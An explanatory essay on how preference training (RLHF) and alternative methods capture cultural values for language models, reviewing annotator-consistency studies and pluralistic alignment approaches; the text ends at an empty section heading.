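# Specifying cultural values for language models: alternatives to pairwise preference judgements

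## What a value specification is and how preference training works

A value specification is an explicit account of the standards a language model should follow when answering people. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, but this stage does not define what a good answer is. Developers do that in later training, and the best-known method is preference training. They show people two answers, ask which one they prefer, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. This method does not require a written standard. Researchers who want an explicit standard have tried questionnaires, written principles and interviews, partly because users live in many cultures and disagree about what matters.

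Suppose a woman is offered a good job abroad, but her father is 79, lives alone and has begun to need help most days. She asks a language model whether she should turn the job down.

Answer A is that she should stay, because her father looked after her when she could not look after herself, caring for him is now her responsibility, and other jobs will come. Answer B is that she should go, because she has the right to direct her own life even though her father is frail, and she can pay for good care and fly home often. Both answers are polite, clear and free of factual mistakes. They rest on different values, and more facts about visas or the price of care would not be enough by themselves to choose between them.

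### From a choice to a number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that a second model, trained to predict human judgements, scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became standard. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

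They began with GPT-3, a model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 further prompts, the contractors judged answers instead of writing them. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Every ranking breaks down into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, and each pair is a pairwise comparison, a judgement only of which of two answers is better. An annotator (a person paid to make such judgements) given the woman's question would see Answer A and Answer B and pick one. Some projects also ask how much better it is. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better",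 but developers still reduce the grade to a win or loss before training.

The comparisons then train a reward model, which is itself a language model with its last layer altered so that it gives each answer a single score. The link between scores and choices is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

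Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted choices depend only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 5.41 and 5.00 give the same predictions as scores of 0.41 and 0.

Training pushes the scores towards the observed choices. For each comparison the reward model incurs a loss of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the winning answer already has much the higher score and large when it has the lower one. Suppose that 100 annotators compare the two answers to the woman's question, and 60 choose A. Write d for the gap r_A − r_B. The average loss is

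L(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

and its slope is σ(d) − 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The general rule, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) puts it, is that the reward model adjusts its predicted win rates until they match the win rates in the data. A 90/10 split would give a gap of about 2.20 and an even split a gap of zero. (Real datasets usually hold only a few judgements on any one pair, so the model has to generalise from similar prompts and will land only near these figures.)

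The 0.41 is a log odds that measures how often annotators choose A. It would be the same whether the 60 people who chose A felt strongly or barely cared, or if all 100 annotators were individually torn.

The last step is optimisation. The language model writes answers to new prompts (about 31,000 in the InstructGPT work), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. Without a constraint, this would lead to strange answers that still score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The training objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a statistical measure of how far the new model is from the old one. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

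The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to those of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the model with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

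In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable answers. In many pipelines, another language model now makes the comparisons, guided by a constitution (a written set of principles used to train or judge a model) or a rubric (a list of criteria for one particular prompt). Nobody outside the leading companies knows how they balance human and machine judgements. The arithmetic of pairs and scores stays the same when a model makes the choices, but the model needs criteria to choose by, so the results now depend more on what the developer writes down.

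### Values, preferences, norms and cultural knowledge

An annotator who picks Answer A has expressed a preference, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, treat as a bare ordering of two options. The ordering can stand for a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better all things considered. These can favour different answers. An annotator might like the warmth of Answer A and still think that the woman ought to go. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that an ordering doesn't record why anyone holds it.

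A value is a standard that a person uses to judge options and considers important in itself. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, take a similar definition from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom values are criteria used in choice that are "not merely instrumental". Their example is choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. The restaurant has to be open and should allow an intimate conversation, but the intimacy is the only one of these the chooser cares about for its own sake. In the woman's case, whether the new employer pays for flights home is an instrumental criterion, while whether her father has someone beside him who loves him may well be a value. Klingefjord et al. also distrust one-word labels such as "tradition" or "freedom" because it is hard to judge an answer by them. They prefer criteria such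 as whether the answer helps the person find people with more life experience to talk to.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model how values turn into preferences in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. The woman first judges each option by each value, so that staying does well on care and leaving does well on self-direction. She then tries to weigh the values against each other, and finally she acts on the result. The weighing can fail. In their example, someone must choose between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom, and may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal. A defender of preferences can reply that a reward score might add up several value judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in that, but object that it depends on the assumption that the values can always be traded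 off on one scale.

A norm, by contrast, is a rule that a group expects its members to follow, whether or not a particular member believes in it. Where the woman grew up, people may expect an unmarried daughter to stay with an ailing parent. She might follow this rule without sharing the value behind it, to spare her father the gossip, or she might hold the value strongly but break the rule because she thinks her brother should do his part.

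Cultural knowledge means knowing, for example, that the expectation exists, how neighbours treat people who flout it, whether the law requires adult children to support their parents, and how families there regard care homes. A model can be right or wrong about these facts, and it could know all of them and still give either answer. A high score on a quiz about customs therefore doesn't show which values guide the model's advice.

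*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that AI researchers rarely deal explicitly with the difference between values and preferences. Its example is the popular goal of a "helpful, honest and harmless" assistant, in which helpfulness roughly concerns usefulness to the user, harmlessness concerns norms, and honesty falls somewhere between. In reinforcement learning, as Lambert warns, "value" is also a technical term for a numerical estimate of future reward, and papers on RLHF use both senses without always distinguishing them.

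### What counts as a culture

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) uses a definition of culture from anthropology: a shared system of meanings, values and practices within a group. This definition leaves open which groups to consider, and researchers have mostly chosen them for convenience.

Language is the most convenient choice because every question a user types is written in one, while users seldom mention their religion or region. But people who share a language can differ in culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish that might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. These people differ in their beliefs about health and in the care they can get. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) makes the same point about English and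 Portuguese. A woman writing in Portuguese could be a Catholic in Porto or a Muslim in northern Mozambique.

Country is the usual unit in survey research, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides the best evidence of how much it explains. The researchers put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial language models and measured how close the models' answers came to those of each of 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in closeness as 15 social characteristics taken together, including education, income, occupation and religion. Country and these characteristics combined explained substantially more than either did alone, so country does not account for everything. This evidence bears on people's values only indirectly, because it measures how close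 their answers are to those of language models, and the researchers prompted the models only in English.

Wightman and colleagues summarise an older dispute behind this result. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues answered ten years later that nations are still strong cultural units, with more influence than demographic groups within a country or religions that cross borders. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because country may well be the best single predictor of a person's values even if most of the variation is among people from the same country.

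Religion and community have the opposite weakness to country. Members of one religion live in different countries, under different laws and customs. A community can be as small as an online forum. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites work in which researchers trained models on posts from particular Reddit forums and obtained answers that members of those forums preferred. A forum for people who care for elderly parents would be sensible to consult about the woman's question, though it would under-represent people who took the job.

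One solution is to test whether a group has a shared view before treating it as a culture. Pothugunta and Lalor do this with cultural consensus theory, a technique from anthropology. It measures how well the agreement among a group's members fits a single shared set of answers, then estimates those answers. They apply it topic by topic, so a country could turn out to be one culture on corruption and several on migration. However, they sort countries into "single-culture" and "multi-culture" using an index of ethnic diversity as a proxy, which puts Germany and the Netherlands in the single-culture group despite their large immigrant minorities.

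### Targets and measurements

An alignment target is the explicit object that developers train a model towards and judge it against, such as a dataset, a set of principles or a distribution of opinions. Klingefjord and colleagues define it more technically as a data structure that a developer can turn into an objective function, a quantity that training can raise or lower. In RLHF, the target is the set of comparisons. The aim of "respecting human values" is not yet a target, because nobody can compute from it whether Answer A should score above Answer B.

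They also list six criteria for a target. It should be fine-grained enough to guide behaviour in particular situations, carry over to new ones, and improve as more people contribute. It should also resist manipulation, have the agreement of the people it affects, and be open to inspection. The list suits the format they propose, but most of it is hard to dispute.

Any target built from what people say or choose also depends on measurement, which can lack reliability or validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. An annotator's choice is reliable if they see the woman's question again next month and pick the same answer. Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what its users take it to capture. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that measurements can be reliable without being valid. When asked which answer is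 more helpful, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may choose consistently, but their data will not measure any single thing called helpfulness.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which is respectable for such varied material, since random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time. But contractors can agree because they followed the same instructions, or disagree because they consistently hold different values. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether their choices record values, which needs to be tested directly.

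### The steps and the choice at each

Klingefjord and colleagues divide the work into eliciting values, reconciling them into a target, and training a model on that target. A developer needs a few more steps to evaluate the result.

1. **Test the evidence.** The developer has to decide which existing judgements count as evidence of values. A vote for Answer A may record a belief about what children owe their parents, or a taste for shorter paragraphs.
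2. **Decide whose values count.** The woman, her father, her compatriots and the model's users everywhere are all candidates. The developer must also decide what the model does when they disagree: recommend one course, set out both, or answer from a viewpoint that she names.
3. **Choose an instrument.** A questionnaire item on whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents yields numbers from thousands of people. An interview yields reasons, usually from far fewer.
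4. **Write the specification.** The same material could become a principle about family obligations, a record that 60% would advise her to stay, or a map of which value people judge wiser in which situation.
5. **Train.** The developer turns the specification into example answers, scores or instructions for a judging model, and sets how far the model may move from its starting point.
6. **Check the result.** Somebody has to pick the test questions and the people who judge the answers, preferably not the ones who supplied the training data.

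Annotators seldom make these choices. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators supply the "human preferences" while project managers and clients often select which values take priority. Early choices also limit later ones. A team that recruits annotators by country and never asks about religion cannot later check whether the model's advice on ageing parents suits Catholics and Muslims equally well.

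## Testing whether preference data records values

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers to the woman's question and 60 choose Answer A, which advises her to stay with her father. It could be that 60 people think she should stay, or that only 20 firmly think so and the other 80 have no view and pick at random, since about 40 of those 80 would also choose A. The reward model learns a score gap of 0.41 in both cases.

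Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers need to know which of these situations they are in before deciding how to combine people's preferences. Survey researchers and psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1960s and developed most of the useful concepts.

### What an annotator's choice can record

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on people who had answered the same policy questions more than once, months apart. On many issues, many people's first and later answers were almost uncorrelated. He concluded that these people had answered without having an opinion, and he called such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results change a great deal when the questionnaire offers "don't know", an option that annotators who must pick A or B don't have.

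Seven years later the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a big prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, which somebody with a fixed ranking wouldn't do. Slovic later argued that people often have no such ranking and build a preference while answering, called a constructed preference, from whatever the question makes prominent. An annotator might choose Answer A if the prompt dwells on the father's loneliness, and Answer B if it dwells on the years the daughter spent training for this job.

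A constructed preference can still have values behind it. John Zaller, another political scientist, proposed in 1992 that people hold many considerations and answer from the ones that come to mind. If he is right, someone who changes their answer may have no values that bear on the question, or may hold two strong values that conflict. Asking the same question twice does not distinguish these cases, and many annotators seem likely to be torn over the woman's question.

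Annotators can also unknowingly answer different questions, as when one reads "helpful" as informative and another as comforting. They might agree about what the woman should do and still choose different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a measurement artefact, along with mistakes such as misreading the scale. Personalising the model to each annotator would be the wrong response, because the instructions are at fault.

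A genuine preference is stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related opinions, and predicts what they do. This standard may be too strict for moral questions, since a person who thinks harder about ageing parents and sincerely changes their mind would fail it.

### Four consistency checks

The practical proposal is to ask annotators more than once and see what moves their answers.

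| Check | What the researcher does | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeats the same item in a later session | The annotator has no opinion |
| Wording | Asks the same thing in different words | The annotator built a preference from surface features |
| Order | Swaps the positions of the two answers | The annotator is careless, or anchors on what comes first |
| Related items | Asks about the same value through different items | The annotator has no coherent position, or an unsettled one |

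For pairwise choices, the time score is the share of repeated items on which an annotator picks the same answer both times. Guessing gives a score of about 0.5, so even 80% agreement could mean that annotators had stable opinions on only 60% of the items and guessed on the rest (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. With 20 items, someone who guesses every time will match on 14 or more about 6% of the time, so the check will catch most heavy guessers but leave considerable uncertainty about other annotators. For scores on a 100-point scale, exact agreement is too strict a standard, so the researcher has to choose how large a difference to tolerate.

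The wording check is hard to build because a careful annotator should answer two versions of a question differently if their meanings differ even slightly. In a small survey, the same team wrote two versions of a rating question about an answer to someone whose ageing parents kept falling. One asked how much the participant liked the answer, and the other asked how much they preferred it. The words are close, but only "prefer" invites a comparison.

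None of the four checks can detect people who read a criterion differently but consistently. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will still choose the comforting answer a month later, when the question is reworded, when the answers are shown in the opposite order, and on related items. To find this problem, researchers have to interview annotators about how they understood the criterion, or test statistically whether an item works the same way in different groups, which a later section covers. This matters a lot for work on culture. If annotators in one country think that helpful advice should respect a parent's wishes, while annotators in another think it should follow the user's own, they may disagree about the word, the underlying value or both, and researchers can't tell which from high consistency alone.

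### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues reanalysed two datasets to see how often these problems arise. One, PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial subjects, and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Nearly all the conversations are in English.

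For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts, rather than answers to them, from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The team had used a language model to write variants of thousands of existing prompts at 11 levels of harm, then selected a final set with many borderline cases.

Ghafouri's team looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They chose 15 because it was roughly one standard deviation of the differences within annotators. In PRISM, 136 of the compared pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent, and 91 of the 100 annotators had at least one such pair.

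These percentages overstate the problem. The team matched PRISM pairs by the similarity of the prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had the same answer text. An annotator who scores a good answer 80 and a poor answer to the same prompt 50 is rating correctly. A wider search of PRISM raises the rate to about 55%, but it has the same weakness, and probably a worse case of it, because PRISM participants scored several models' answers to each opening prompt.

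The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. It rests on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of these pairs the two prompts differed in how harmful they were. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records its pupils' grades and the other asked what personal details the school holds. By the researchers' classification, about 106 of the 240 large differences went in the direction they had predicted. If those count as correct, and gaps between prompts that mean the same count against an annotator only when they exceed 30 points, the rate falls to 11.6%.

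Both datasets also contain ratings, whereas RLHF usually trains on choices, so none of these percentages is an error rate for pairwise comparisons. Suppose an annotator gives Answer A 80 and Answer B 40 on Monday, then 60 and 20 on Friday. Both ratings count as inconsistent because they moved by 20 points, but A scores higher on both days. Conversely, two answers with nearly equal scores could swap places after shifts of only a few points, which would not count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule. Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets also give reason to doubt that scores and choices follow the same ranking.

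### The 44 repeated cases

A stricter test uses only the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. There were 44 such cases, with scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and sorted it by the type of response it seemed to reflect.

They classed 25 of the 44 (57%) as non-attitudes. In one of these, a participant typed "Hello" three times, got the same polite greeting each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 (32%) looked like constructed preferences. One example was a pair of scores, 87 and 54, for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find balanced or evasive. Four cases (9%) looked like mistakes. In one of them, the model repeated the user's question, and the participant scored this 47 and 1. The team saw a genuine but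 unsettled view in one case, where a participant gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

The researchers selected these cases because the scores disagreed, so the 57% figure does not show how much preference data is noise. They give no count of identical repeats with stable scores, so readers cannot calculate how common non-attitudes are. The content is also unusual, since the largest group, 18 of the 44 cases, consisted of generic exchanges such as greetings and thanks. Only four cases involved contested values, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and none as a non-attitude.

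The sorting is also partly circular. The coder classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine what preference anyone might have about it, so it is unsurprising that all 18 generic cases were non-attitudes. The team acknowledges that the classification is interpretive and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently. Still, it is hard to think of a stable standard that would give the same greeting both 10 and 100, and a reward model trained on both scores would learn from each.

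### Changes of wording

In three of the seven PluriHarms pairs, the two prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. An annotator's two scores were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. The largest gap came from an annotator who scored one wording of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and the other at 0.

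Among the three pairs of prompts, gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 24.2% of cases for the reactor prompts and 22.2% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. Nearly all of the evidence therefore comes from the two technical pairs. Many annotators probably couldn't tell whether "suppressing" a shutdown is worse than "ignoring" an alarm, so inconsistent ratings of the reactor prompts don't show that their values are inconsistent. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the team says independent checking would help.

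On the four pairs that did differ, 7.9% of annotators' judgements went in the wrong direction by more than 15 points, for instance by rating a graphic request about cruelty to a cat as much less harmful than a milder one. The survey mentioned earlier gave broadly similar results, but it had 15 participants and two reworded harm prompts, and only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

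The wording test shows that large swings happen and that the same person can give different judgements when a prompt is phrased differently. It can't show how often this happens on moral questions, and none of the seven pairs includes a question like the woman's.

### Whether inconsistency changes the verdict

If unstable answers were random, they would mostly cancel out when a developer averaged many of them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't. For each annotator and each theme, such as harm to children or privacy, they calculated

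inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / variance expected from random groups of the same annotator's scores

A ratio near 1 means that the theme does not help predict the person's scores. Most annotators had ratios below 1, which is some evidence that their scores had structure. Those with below-median ratios rated prompts an average of 13 points more harmful than the others did. The team then simulated a small project by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. They report that leaving out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

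The paper's headline figure may combine two separate counts. Its appendix lists 17 flips among 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half of annotators vote, and another 11 when only the less consistent half vote. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%.

The larger problem is that the ratio compares an annotator's scores for different prompts on one theme, not repeated scores for the same prompt, and PluriHarms deliberately uses prompts that vary in how harmful they are. An annotator who carefully separates mild from severe requests about children will have a high variance within that theme and may look inconsistent. Someone who gives every prompt on the theme a 95 will look very consistent and will also rate prompts as more harmful on average. This could account for at least part of the link between consistency and severity. Because many prompts were borderline, it would also help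 to know how many verdicts flip when a random half of the annotators is removed.

Li and colleagues interpret the variation in their dataset differently, as disagreement between people with different perspectives. They found that safety models predicted people's ratings better when adjusted to each individual. That would be unlikely if the ratings were mostly noise, although a model could improve somewhat by learning that one annotator uses the top of the scale more than another. Annotators' traits alone explained only about 2% of the variance, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Both teams may well be right about part of the variation, but a dataset in which each person rates each prompt once can't show how much each explanation accounts for.

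### Inattention, noise and cost

The most obvious objection is that these annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the rest did well on prompts with clear answers. The same people who could tell a weather question from a trafficking question produced 100-point swings on the reactor prompts. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that annotators were careless throughout, but a weaker one to the possibility of occasional lapses, which seem likely in anyone who rates 150 prompts in a row. The distinction may not matter much for training, since a score from a lapse is no better a guide to values than a score from someone with no opinion.

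A statistician might instead say that reward models already assume noise, and that a richer noise model could handle the rest. The authors are sympathetic, but they point out that the errors follow patterns, such as a reaction to alarming words, and a modeller has to know the pattern to correct for it. Identifying the pattern requires repeated or reworded items, which most datasets lack. The authors also accept that models trained with RLHF work well in practice, and offer a few possible explanations, including that the human evaluations share the flaws of the training data. Whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model is still an open question, and probably the one developers care about most.

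The simplest check adds little to the cost of collecting preference data. A project that buys 10,000 judgements at $0.50 each spends $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Including reworded items raises the overhead to an estimated 15–25%. Full retests with interviews and comparisons between groups add 50% or more. A developer could reasonably start with the $250 check and use the results to decide whether more testing is justified.

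### The reasons annotators give

An annotator may have a stable preference for reasons unrelated to values, such as one answer being clearer or better informed. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, looked for evidence of this in the written feedback that PRISM participants gave after their conversations. They sampled 200 participants and 775 conversations from the parts of PRISM where participants were supposed to discuss values or controversial topics. A language model labelled the reasons people gave for preferring some answers over others, assigning as many labels per conversation as the feedback supported.

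Agreement with the participant's values or cultural perspective came up in 11.4% of the conversations. Helpfulness came up in 55.7%, factual quality in 29.5%, fluency in 17.4% and the presence of several viewpoints in 11.7%. The 11.4% is low, given that values should have been unusually likely to come up in these conversations.

The team also measured how far apart the chosen and rejected answers were in the values they expressed. If values drove the choices, one might expect people to mention them more as that distance grew. The shares mentioning values were 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%, from the closest quarter of pairs to the most distant. Yao and colleagues stress that the shares don't rise steadily. But with about 200 conversations in each quarter, the differences among the last three figures could easily be chance, while the gap between 5.7% and the rest is harder to attribute to chance.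 People seem to mention values more often when the answers differ in values at all.

Values can influence preferences even when nobody mentions them. Participants explained their preferences in general terms, and "helpful" is the ordinary word for an answer one likes. A man who believes that children owe their parents care might call Answer A more helpful because it "understood the situation", and the classifier would label that reason as helpfulness. People also tend not to mention what they take for granted, so widely shared values would be the easiest to leave out. The paper says that its labels describe stated reasons and don't identify what caused the preference, but it also concludes that general quality predominantly shapes these preferences, which is a causal claim.

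The result does show that a developer who has only the choices can't tell which of them are based on values, and can't assume that most are, even in conversations about controversial subjects. A better test would keep the quality of the answers fixed, vary the values they express, and see whether people's choices change.

### Views that no candidate answer expresses

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) came close to running that test in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, though their main concern was different. Annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown, so if a language model writes all of them and they all express the same outlook, no choice can reveal a preference for another outlook. In their example, a user says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but the data can't show that preference if every candidate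 reply is secular.

The team surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast. Every prompt came with four short answers. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The same model wrote the other three to express opposite ends of a value dimension and a balance between them, and the researchers picked and labelled those three by hand.

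Most of the prompts used one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions. The woman's question involves both dimensions, and Answer A is clearly the more traditional answer.

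Participants in all five countries varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the answers. In English, almost all the models came out as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of participants scored within the models' range. The models varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

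The 41% comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer. Americans picked that answer 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded it because it usually expressed the same values as one of the other answers and would have tilted the set towards those values. That is a fair reason, but it means the 41% only describes choices people made when they didn't pick the default. With the default included, participants' scores shift towards self-expression, though a substantial minority in every country still leans towards survival values and the traditional–secular dimension stays balanced.

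Some of the spread may also come from people with no opinion. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, so perhaps seven on each, and about three of those would count after the exclusions. Someone picking at random among the three remaining answer options would have an average within a sixth of the scale from either end about 30% of the time. Each participant judged a prompt only once, so the survey can't distinguish random choosers from committed traditionalists. This weakens the evidence for how much people differ more than the evidence that the models are alike.

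The variation also lay almost entirely within countries. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries well in answers about God, abortion or national pride, but they didn't do so for wedding toasts and travel tips. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, a developer can't assume that a country's average in a values survey predicts which answers people there will like.

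### Sampling answers that differ

The usual way to produce candidate answers is to sample several independently from a model, with some randomness in the choice of words. This gives different phrasings of much the same view. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. More randomness didn't reliably help.

The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. The researchers did this by asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither value. So the models could already express these values but didn't do so by default.

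To test whether this improves training, the team built three versions of the PRISM data. One kept PRISM's original answers, sampled independently from 21 models, one used independent samples from a single Llama model, and one used negatively correlated samples from that same model. GPT-4o then simulated an annotator who always favours one end of a value scale, such as the traditional end, and the team trained two Llama models on its choices using several standard methods. When trained on either of the independently sampled datasets, the models beat their original versions on the chosen value only about half the time, no better than chance. When trained on the negatively correlated samples from the single Llama model, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

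The annotator in this experiment was a machine with a single fixed value, and the same machine judged the results. This setup can show that a value has to appear among the candidates before training can pick it up, but not that human choices between such candidates record values. Including different values among the candidates may even interfere somewhat with recording the annotators' own, because four answers with sharply different outlooks make values prominent, and people who form their preferences on the spot will then base them on values. An annotator who would normally have chosen the clearest advice for the woman might start thinking about filial duty only because one candidate mentions it. It is hard to say whether this distorts the annotator's preference or draws out something she cares about, and Zaller's account allows for both.

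The team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of their choice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one person per prompt. The dataset can therefore show a 6–4 split on a single question, but the same ten people would have to choose again to show how much of the split was guesswork.

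## Deciding whose values count and what the model should do with disagreement

Suppose repeated questioning confirms that, of 100 people, 60 firmly believe the woman should stay with her father and 40 firmly believe she should go. The developer still has to decide what the model should tell her and whether these were the right 100 people to ask. Both decisions come before measurement because they determine which questions to ask and who should answer them.

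### What the model does with disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a model can do when people disagree, and later researchers have largely adopted its terms.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of defensible views on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window is

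W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

and the model should cover all of it, either in several answers or in one that combines them. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers can also exclude answers for other reasons, such as safety. An Overton answer to the woman might be:

> Many people would stay because they see caring for a parent as a duty they can't fulfil with money. Many others would go because they think a parent's needs shouldn't decide the course of a child's life. Some would look for a compromise, such as a later start date, a one-year contract or sharing the care with a sibling. Have you asked your father what he wants?

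Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a stated perspective when asked to. The model receives a question and an attribute, which can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and its answer has to follow from that attribute. If the woman says that she puts duty to parents before career and wants advice on that basis, the answer might be:

> On that view you should turn the job down while your father needs help most days. Paid carers could meet his practical needs, but you regard looking after him as your own responsibility.

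A model can tailor its answer to a value more easily than to a group. If she says only that she is Catholic, the model has no single faithful answer, because Catholics disagree about cases like hers, and telling every Catholic to stay would be stereotyping. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an Overton window may be the better approach within such a group.

Faithfulness also depends on the model's reasons for its conclusion. Someone who puts duty first would advise the woman to stay. A model could give the same advice because she might otherwise lose her inheritance, a reason that person would reject. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares models on decisions made by organisations, found a similar gap in one domain, where models with similar output accuracy had very different scores for following the intended decision process.

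Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a specified population gives it. With a 60–40 split, the model would tell the woman to stay 60% of the time and to go 40% of the time. If she asked in two separate conversations, she would get conflicting advice 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). This is a poor way to advise anyone, but researchers need it when a model stands in for a population, for example to try out a survey before paying for real respondents. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a distributional model will often express harmful opinions if those opinions are common in the population.

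They list advice among the natural uses of Overton pluralism, and it looks like the best default for the woman's question. But it can create false balance. If 97 of 100 people gave one answer and three gave the other, a paragraph for each answer would mislead her about how much support each has. The model could correct this by stating the level of support, but telling her that "60% of people would stay" could pressure her to stay.

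Developers who don't choose among these behaviours still end up with one. Sorensen's team gave multiple-choice opinion questions to several older models before and after alignment training, and measured how far each model's answers were from those of real people in a given country, with zero meaning identical. For Google's Gemma and respondents in Japan, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 after alignment training. It rose for every model they tested on these questions, though sometimes only slightly.

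### Whose judgements define success

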